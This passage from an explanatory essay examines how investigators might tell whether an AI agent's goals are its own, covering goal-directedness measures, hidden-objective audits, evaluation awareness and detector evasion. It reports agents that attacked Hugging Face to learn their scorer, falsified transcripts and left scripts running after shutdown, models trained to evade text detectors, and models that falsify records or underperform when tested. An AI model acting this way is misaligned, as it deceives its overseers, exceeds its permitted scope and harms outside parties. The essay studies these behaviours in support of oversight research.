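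Automatic collection also introduces errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The DseWiki edits began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the activity to spring 2024. A separate entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates it to May 2023. Counting incidents by the dates in these summaries would record the same activity twice, both times in the wrong year.

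Even with correct dates, the total depends on what counts as one incident. The activity on DseWiki and the 23 other sites that Von Arx's group identified could count as one incident, because the same swarm was probably responsible, or as 24, because each site's owner had to clean up separately.

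## Can anyone tell whether an agent's goals are its own?

OpenAI's acknowledgement of the DseWiki agents does not settle what the agents were trying to achieve. They may have posted answers on a wiki to finish their assigned questions, or to pursue a goal that nobody had given them. To tell which, an investigator needs a way to find out what the goal was and a criterion for calling a goal the agent's own.

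### Three criteria that can disagree

One sign that a goal is an agent's own is that nobody instructed the agent to pursue it. Another is that the agent keeps pursuing it when the situation changes, and a third is that the agent pursues it even when this makes it do worse at its assigned task.

These criteria often give different answers. Suppose the consultant on the residents' forum tells her agent to campaign against closing the car park. The table lists some things the agent might then do.

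| What the agent does | Nobody instructed it | It persists | It costs the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the council's website for the date of the vote | yes | yes | no |
| Obeys an instruction to be polite, and loses arguments | no | yes | yes |
| Spends one evening discussing hedgehogs | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions cycle lanes in every thread, with no harm to the campaign | yes | yes | no |
| Mentions cycle lanes in every thread, and drives supporters away | yes | yes | yes |

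Checking the date of the vote is an ordinary step towards the consultant's goal, while the harmless posts about cycle lanes may serve a goal of the agent's own. Yet both get the same three answers. To tell them apart, somebody would have to change the circumstances. For example, once the council announces the date, the agent should stop checking the website, but it might keep mentioning cycle lanes.

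In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) also treat autonomy (operating without outside guidance), goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time as separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

Each criterion can also mislead by itself. An instruction may reach the agent through a standing document or another agent, as happened on Moltbook. A goal may persist only because the agent rereads a note about it every morning. An agent may also harm its assigned task through incompetence.

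A goal is the agent's own in this sense if the operator didn't ask for it. Training shapes everything a model does, so a goal can be the agent's own even if its developer put it there by accident.

### Inferring a goal from choices

An outsider's main evidence is what the agent chooses to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

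In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. To measure how strongly the mouse is directed at the cheese, an investigator first writes the supposed goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Here, getting the cheese has a value of +1 and missing it has a value of −1.

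The investigator then imagines a range of mice with that goal and different levels of skill, from one that always goes the wrong way, through one that moves at random, to one that never makes a mistake. For each level of success, the model uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and the skill. ("Entropy" is a measure of this randomness.) Finally, the investigator finds the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one and compares its predictions with those of a coin toss:

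MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the imaginary mice, *d* is the real mouse's choice, *s* is what it knew when it chose, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what the real mouse does.

With one choice between two options, log(1/*n*) is log(1/2), or −0.69. If the mouse moves at random, no model can predict its moves better than chance, and the score is 0. If it always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts each move with probability 1. Log 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. The score is then 0.19, much less than 80% of 0.69.

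MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directed behaviour over random behaviour. Scores from separate choices add up, so after ten choices the mouse that never misses scores 6.9, which means the observations favour the cheese hypothesis over chance by 1,024 to 1. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, ten choices typically give odds of about 7 to 1.

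The only data the method needs from the agent is a record of its choices, but it also needs a model of what else the agent could have done and what would have followed. Such a model is easy to build for a mouse with two moves. On the forum, an agent can write almost any sentence, so a moderator would have to simplify, for example by recording only whether each post is for or against closing the car park. Another moderator might simplify differently and get a different score.

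A high score doesn't show whether the goal is the agent's own. If the consultant's agent argues against the closure every night, it will get the highest possible score for the goal she gave it. To look for a goal of the agent's own, the moderator would have to score its posts against something the consultant never requested, such as cycle lanes, and focus on threads where that aim conflicts with hers.

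When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator test a set of candidate goals and use whichever best predicts the agent's behaviour. The set has to be limited, because it could otherwise include the goal of doing exactly what this agent does in each situation, which would perfectly predict any consistent behaviour without explaining it.

### The same behaviour, the opposite goal

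A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because their measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the result could make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance. The mouse would then count as avoiding cheese, though it may be looking for cheese and always getting the direction wrong.

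Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. The resulting behaviour is *p*(*R*). They then define a perverse planner, −*p*, which treats every reward as its opposite:

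(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

Now give the perverse planner the opposite reward. The two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A competent agent with one goal and a perversely incompetent agent with the opposite goal behave identically in every situation. An account that argues well against closing the car park could belong to a skilled opponent of the closure or to a supporter who is always wrong about how to help. Reading more posts won't settle which, because both would write the same ones.

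Preferring simpler explanations gives an observer little reason to reject the second explanation, far-fetched as it seems, because it is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, which make the program hardly any longer.

The simplest explanations of an agent's behaviour are useless. One is that the agent wants nothing and just has the behaviour built in. Another is that it wants only to do whatever it does at each moment. An explanation that people would find reasonable is longer because it has to include the agent's particular mistakes and biases. Part of this argument is informal, because an explanation's length as a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the reasonable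 explanation the shortest.

Writing about how to infer human preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planning that they can't get from the behaviour itself. They point out that people often agree on when somebody has acted irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

It is natural to assume that an AI agent doesn't systematically do the reverse of what it is trying to do. An agent that reliably books the flight its user asked for gives good grounds for this assumption. The assumption helps less when an agent behaves well now because good behaviour serves some later purpose. Such an agent is competent and behaves the same during the test as an agent with no hidden purpose, so an investigator needs evidence beyond that behaviour to tell them apart.

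### Looking inside the agent

One source of such evidence is a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from them, such as where the model represents an object as being. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with tests of behaviour.

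Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B (2025), an openly released OpenAI model. It received a text map of a square grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The team used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze. They made ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in all. They then compared each step with the shortest route.

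The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. When the researchers mirrored, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly. So the agent seemed to be heading for the goal square rather than following a habit such as drifting to the right. The errors on hard grids are harder to interpret from behaviour alone, because an agent will wander whether it can't find the way or isn't trying to.

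The probes help with that difficulty. Arghal and colleagues found that the activations contained a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A step in the wrong direction may therefore be sensible given a faulty map, which would be evidence of a mistake rather than a different goal. The activations held more information about the overall layout before the model's written reasoning and more about the next move afterwards.

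The researchers also placed a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Nobody had told it to seek keys for their own sake, but it needed one to finish the task.

They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, a difference that could easily be chance.

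The agent's pursuit of the useless key comes close to meeting all three criteria for a goal of its own, if they are taken literally. The agent had no instruction to collect the key, went after it in two kinds of grid, and lost some efficiency by doing so. A more modest explanation is that it went after the key because keys usually matter in games and the prompt explained what a key was. An investigator who saw a more capable agent collect passwords it didn't need would have to consider the same kind of explanation.

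This kind of study requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can get that for an open model, but for a closed one usually only the developer can. Arghal and colleagues knew what to train the probes to find because they had assigned the goal square themselves. To probe for an unknown goal, researchers would first have to guess what it might be. Even then, a probe can show that some information is present in the activations without showing that the model acts on it.

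### Searching for a goal that somebody has hidden

Marks and colleagues planted a goal in a language model to test whether investigators could discover it without knowing it in advance. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise as practice for "alignment audits", systematic investigations into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a language model that researchers deliberately trained to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the rating was wrong. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they make mistakes, such as giving high marks to answers with some irrelevant feature. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

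The team first gave the model invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Learning 47 separate habits would not have produced this result, so the model had learned something more general. Its behaviour persisted in situations it had not been trained on, as the second criterion requires.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could search the training data, but the fourth could not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on that access. One failed team is weak evidence for this, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. Other researchers can now try the exercise because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing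 Game Model Organism*, released a copy of such a model.

*AuditBench*, a larger test by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All 56 were then trained further, by one of two methods, not to confess to it.

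The investigator was also an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025). It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could do | Access it needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and set the model's standing instructions | an ordinary developer account | 35.5% |
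| Also have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | control of the exact input | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write the user's side of many conversations | control of the exact input | 53.2% |
| Also supply the opening words of many of the model's replies | control of the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Also adjust the activations to make the model more honest | the model's internals | 22.3% |

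Surprisingly, the tool with the deepest access did worst. Some tools that used the model's internals helped with models trained on documents. Among those models, in the group with the weaker training against confession, success with such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference with models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators sometimes ignored or misread a good clue that a tool had produced. A better investigator might get more from the same tools, so their ranking may change.

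How a model acquired its behaviour mattered more than most of the tools did. With the best tool, more than 80% of runs succeeded on models trained on documents. The tool's advantage mostly disappeared on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with an accidental goal would resemble.

All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a hidden goal in an ordinary model. Ten guesses per audit give it many chances to do so. If hidden goals are rare, most reports of them could be false alarms, for the same reason that most of the forum detector's alarms were.

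An audit also requires access to the model. A moderator can ask a suspicious account about its goals, but she can't set its standing instructions, put words at the start of its replies or search its training data. Even a cooperative developer can't fully audit an agent by auditing only its model, because some of the agent's goals may be in its memory files or in messages from other agents.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

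Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, and somebody has to choose the model.

They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. Each answer describes a slightly different goal, and there are endlessly many. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't.

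Their other main objection concerns settings with more than one agent. If two competing mice are in the grid, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the second mouse has to model the first, which is also modelling the second. The calculations soon become impractical. A method that treats one agent as the only decision-maker avoids them but describes a different situation.

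The case of the missing cheese is the easiest to answer. MEG gives every mouse in an empty grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all the mice are equally directed at the cheese. This problem seems fixable by testing the mice in a grid that has cheese, without giving up on measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what an agent can do, then how much of that ability it uses, which separates a weak agent from an unwilling one. Arghal and colleagues, who discuss the argument directly, suggest another remedy, which is to compare an agent's choices with its own internal map instead of the true one.

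Having many descriptions of a goal is a problem only when they predict different behaviour, and then an experiment can often show which one fits. An investigator can swap the cheese for another piece, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, it matters little which one we use. For example, the forum's moderator doesn't need to know whether the agent opposes the closure for ever or only until the vote.

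Part of the argument still holds, because every score depends on the candidates and situations that somebody selected. But two investigators who agree on those in advance should get the same result, which is objective enough for comparing agents in a controlled test. The objection about the company an agent keeps is harder to answer, because agents on the open internet increasingly work in groups.

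### Does a stated want change what the agent does elsewhere?

Agents on Moltbook often announced what they wanted. In *Moltbook* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander suggests checking such statements by asking whether they have real causes and real effects, which doesn't require first deciding whether an agent really feels anything.

Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on its user's cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the site exists and if agents complain more when a project is going badly. To look for effects, the user could tell the agent the next day to make money, and let the agent choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If agents that have complained choose the shop more often than agents that haven't, the complaint predicts behavior outside Moltbook. Similarly, Alexander asks whether agents whose religion forbids using tools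 on the Sabbath actually stop using them at work.

The test doesn't depend on whether an agent wants something or is playing a character who wants it. Alexander imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so thoroughly that he raises an army and overthrows the mayor, and by then it hardly matters to the mayor whether he is acting.

The test is also practical, because it needs only a record of what the agent does in two places, not access to the model. But it works best for the agent's user, who can see both the complaint and the work, while a moderator sees only the forum. It also needs a comparison group, because agents might prefer shops to cryptocurrency even if they had never complained.

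A positive result would still not show where the preference came from. An OpenClaw agent keeps notes, and one that wrote "I hate crypto sites" on Monday may read the note on Tuesday and act on it. The user could delete the note and give the agent the same choice again. If the preference disappeared, it was in the memory file; otherwise, it probably came from the model or another instruction.

Alexander describes a case where this would have been useful. The agent eudaemon_0 picked up the Islamic idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from an agent that reminded its user of prayer times, and then brought it up everywhere. As far as anyone knows, no person had told it to. Alexander guesses that a messaging tool had placed the other agent's words permanently in eudaemon_0's instructions. If he is right, eudaemon_0 kept bringing up the idea because it reread those words every time it ran.

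### Why did agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders were later able to read the agents' written reasoning, which is unusual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

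Each agent's task, from a test called ExploitGym, was to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through a shared software store, and within hours worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

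The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so a calculated flag would have passed. Somebody who saw only the agents' actions would have known that they could produce the winning answer but kept searching for days, and might well have concluded that they had a different goal. Their behaviour makes sense only given their false belief about the scorer, which their reasoning revealed.

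METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
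| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On this evidence, most of the agents were trying to pass their assigned task by means they knew were forbidden. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were attacking anyway, and that it should continue. The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts fit the same motive, because the agents were almost always trying to fool the scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

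The best evidence of a further goal is that some agents took risks for other agents, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do. A few disabled the program they were supposed to break into, which made their own failure almost certain, so that the group could learn what happened next. Others left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents themselves had shut down, and one agent called this altruistic.

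That evidence is weaker than it first appears. Several of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag, so they had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget described its prospects as perhaps "already near zero". The agent that had invented the reporting scripts deleted its own script minutes before finishing, because it estimated that the script might make it fail. Other agents also pressed the volunteers to go ahead, and METR notes that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour without any loyalty to the group.

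Persistence is easier to establish. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, according to OpenAI, agents rebuilt their message board by another method after the company deleted it. Something in these models makes them inclined to contact other agents and work with them, but it is unclear whether that is a goal or only a habit that helps with difficult tasks. The case of the useless key left the same question open on a much smaller scale.

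The same article quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks "going rogue" is the wrong description. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. In her view, such agents exploit shortcuts as machine-learning systems have long done, and talk of rogue AI hides the decisions of the people who built the tests. The article appeared before METR's report and is mainly about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with Hugging Face mentioned as a related case. METR's findings support her point about human decisions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with impossible tasks, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

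But the claim that agents did what they were asked describes their purpose better than their actions. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into one program in one way, and they broke into another company. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. He adds that this has happened even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

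Mitchell and Hobbhahn can both be right, because an agent can pursue an assigned goal by unsanctioned means. But it is unclear whether these agents were pursuing exactly the goal they were assigned. OpenAI wanted to learn whether they could exploit particular weaknesses, while the agents worked towards a passing score, even where they believed they could not pass honestly. If training had taught them to value the score itself, that would be a goal their operator never gave them, similar to the one that Marks and colleagues planted on purpose.

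METR's evidence is not enough to settle this question. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Its classifications came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent's written reasoning is itself a kind of behaviour and may not include everything that influenced the agent.

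Researchers could learn more by giving the same model impossible tasks, telling it convincingly that nobody would score them, and seeing whether it still looked for a way to cheat. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and METR never had the chance to question it.

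## What happens to a test when systems are trained to pass it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to work out what a scorer would accept. Training can carry out a similar search without any reasoning by the agent. A developer has a model write several versions of a reply, runs a detector on them, and adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones the detector rated as human. This training changes whatever the detector measures in the model's replies, but it may leave everything else as it was because it rewards no other change.

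Suppose the residents' forum records how visitors type. A gap detector measures the average time between key presses. An overlap detector measures how often a visitor presses one key before releasing the previous one, which people often do. Say people's average gaps cluster around 180 milliseconds and agents' around 60, both with a standard deviation of 40. If the gap detector flags every session below 120 milliseconds, it catches 93% of agents and wrongly flags 7% of people. Say the overlap detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people.

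An operator then trains the agents against the gap detector alone, until their gaps follow the same bell curve as people's.

| Detector | Agents flagged before training | Agents flagged after training | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| Overlap | 90% | 90% | 5% |

With 100 agents among 10,000 accounts, the gap detector now raises 7 correct alarms and 693 false ones. That makes 1% of its alarms correct, the same as the share of agents among all accounts, so an alarm doesn't help the moderator find agents. The overlap detector works as well as before, because the agents never earned any reward for overlapping keys.

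Real features are seldom this separate. An agent that learns to type more slowly might also hold each key longer, which would change the overlaps too. The operator can also add the overlap detector to the next round of training.

### Models tuned against text detectors

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found much the same pattern in text. They trained three small open models, including Mistral-7B, to write Reddit comments that a chosen detector would rate as human. Of the two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT measures how probable the words are, and StyleDetect compares a comment's style with 100 examples of AI writing. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

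| Detector used in training | AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC of StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Fast-DetectGPT was weak on these comments even before the training. Afterwards it did worse than guessing, because it scored the models' comments as more human than people's. StyleDetect's performance hardly changed, even when the models were trained directly against it. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that "human" is too vague a target for style, since every person writes differently and the training didn't specify whom to imitate.

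StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 examples came from the same models before their training. But a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style scored only about 0.66, so the examples alone don't explain the result.

The researchers then built a system that rewrote AI comments in the style of particular people, and trained it to avoid detection. None of their nine detectors, including those that measure style, worked reliably when given only one comment to judge.

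A developer can train a model to evade a detector without using the detector's verdicts. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on about 7,400 pairs of news articles, one by a person and one by the model, to favour the person's. The table shows how many of the model's articles each detector caught when its threshold allowed 5% false positives.

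| Detector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mage | 99.7% | 5.7% |
| Radar | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 42.8% | 1.0% |

Mage now flagged the model's articles about as often as those written by people. Radar held up best, probably because its makers had trained it against a system that rewrote AI text to escape detection.

The articles had not become much more human overall. Pedrotti and colleagues compared a large set of linguistic features, such as word length and the share of nouns, using a statistic that rises as two groups of texts become easier to separate. The statistic was 0.763 before the training and 0.764 after it. Human raters did little better than guessing before or after the training, and found Llama's articles slightly easier to recognise after it.

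### Detectors that train in return

The maker of a detector can respond by training it on the disguised text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that detectors trained only on ordinary examples did much worse on text that another model had rewritten. Adding text rewritten once to the training data restored their performance, and adding text rewritten twice improved it only a little more.

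That remedy works less well when the model writing the text is also learning from detectors. *PeerReveal* (2026) describes such a test on reviews of scientific papers. The reviews came from versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B (2026), which were trained on feedback from some of the detectors in the study. Before this training, a detector called EditLens missed 1 of 333 AI reviews when set to allow 5% false positives. Afterward, each of the thirteen detectors missed at least 30% at the same false positive rate.

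At a stricter threshold of 1% false positives, the best classifier was one trained on text meant to evade detection, and it still missed 42.9%. At 5%, an ordinary version of the same classifier did better. The reviews covered only 51 papers, so small differences between detectors may not mean much.

Only some of the detectors supplied feedback during training, so the evasion must also have worked on others that didn't. This is worse for the moderator than the typing example, where the overlap detector was unaffected. Text detectors may measure more of the same things than their different designs suggest.

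### The gaming problem

A system can also pass a test that nobody trained it to pass. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described this in a February 2023 essay about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* recounts that in 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings.

Andrews and Birch replied that LaMDA's training data was full of believable descriptions of feelings. According to the extract in YFile (2023), they expected "a form of gaming" even if the model intended nothing, because its makers had designed it to imitate what a person might say. LaMDA's descriptions of its feelings were therefore poor evidence that it felt anything. The gaming problem is that a model trained on human writing can show the markers of a trait without having the trait.

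In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts such a model with a mouse. If a mouse behaves as though it is in pain, nobody has to worry that it has learned what people find persuasive, as a model may have.

Testing a model that was trained on no text about consciousness would probably not solve this problem. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that such a model presumably couldn't understand the questions, and that any model able to understand them has been trained on enough text to imitate the answers.

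The problem clearly applies to conversational tests for humanity. Models have been trained on many examples of the typos, childhood memories and bored replies that mark a writer as human, so a persona prompt only has to bring them out. But researchers can check whether somebody is human, so they can put known people and known machines through a test and count the mistakes, as they did in San Diego. Nobody can do that for sentience, because there is no agreed set of sentient and non-sentient machines to compare.

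Markers outside the text are also harder for a model to pick up by imitation. Ordinary language models learn from writing, which describes people using a mouse but doesn't record how the pointer moved. The browsing agents in the earlier experiments could write like people, but their pointers jumped straight to each button. Somebody would have to train or program them to copy human movement.

For goals, the problem depends on whether the evidence is what an agent writes or what it does. Stories about machines that want freedom are common, so an agent that writes about wanting freedom may just be continuing one. Andrews and Birch imagined a model that might give better evidence of feelings because it kept returning to them whatever it was asked to write, even advertising copy. For the same reason, a goal is more convincing if it keeps interrupting an agent's work. Even then, somebody would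 have to rule out the agent's instructions as the cause. A line in eudaemon_0's instructions, for example, may have kept it writing about sincerity.

Sustained action is harder to dismiss as imitation. If an agent pushes for cycle lanes for months and gives up other things to get them, it has that goal in the sense that matters to the moderator, even if it learned to act that way from a story.

An agent could also game the test by hiding a goal it does have. In the passage quoted by LSE (2023), the essay argues that an AI system without feelings could have many objectives that would be easier to achieve if its users believed it had feelings. Similarly, an agent might achieve more if its developers believed it had no goals of its own.

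### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that hides a goal only during tests has to recognize when somebody is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It undermines tests for an agent's own goals because the agent may follow its assigned task during the test and pursue its own goal the rest of the time.

Suppose an agent would act on a hidden goal in one task out of ten, but never in a task it recognised as a test. An investigator who ran 100 tests would almost certainly see it act on the goal if it recognised none of them, but would have an 81% chance of never seeing this if it recognised all but two.

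Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) traced how this awareness grew during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 (2025) in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog. This part of the training rewarded the model for doing tasks well and came before any safety training. On tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, its written reasoning mentioned such a test in 2% of runs early in this training and in 20.6% at the end.

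The model's training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the model never mentioned alignment testing, so it wasn't just calling every test an alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Metagaming became more common on tests of both alignment and ability. In at least one test, it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

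They then compared the model at the end of this training with OpenAI's released version of o3, which had also gone through safety training. In one test, the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task. In another, it could falsify records of readings above a permitted limit. In a third, they told the model that a high score would prevent its release, to see whether it would deliberately answer badly.

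| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately answering badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The apparent success on falsified records has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

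Other measurements also show models mentioning tests more often after more training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two openly released models that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of training that rewards answers a program can check. That model mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

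Written reasoning shows that a model is aware of being tested only if the model mentions it, so Li and colleagues gave twelve models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on unprompted awareness. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

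A model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour as well as its reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as saying that it found no serious misalignment when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, but that the model talked about being tested so much that Apollo didn't think it had learned much about the model's alignment.

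*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that metagaming does no harm by itself, and they found it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. But a low rate in ordinary use is not very reassuring if metagaming appears mainly when someone tests for misbehaviour.

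A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested also helps the investigator. If its scores for tests and real use followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 would have to mistake more than 60% of real work for tests in order to recognise 98% of tests. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore behave well most of the time in real use too. This protection weakens as models improve, and it depends on making tests look like real work.

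Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, try to measure how much a model depends on the grader without relying on what the model writes. They give copies of a model contrasting beliefs about what earns a reward, to see how far each copy's behaviour follows its belief. They give the example of an agent that learned to run right in a video game because the coin it had to collect was always at that end. Its score couldn't show whether it was pursuing the coin or just running right until somebody moved the coin.

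### Hidden features and several signals at once

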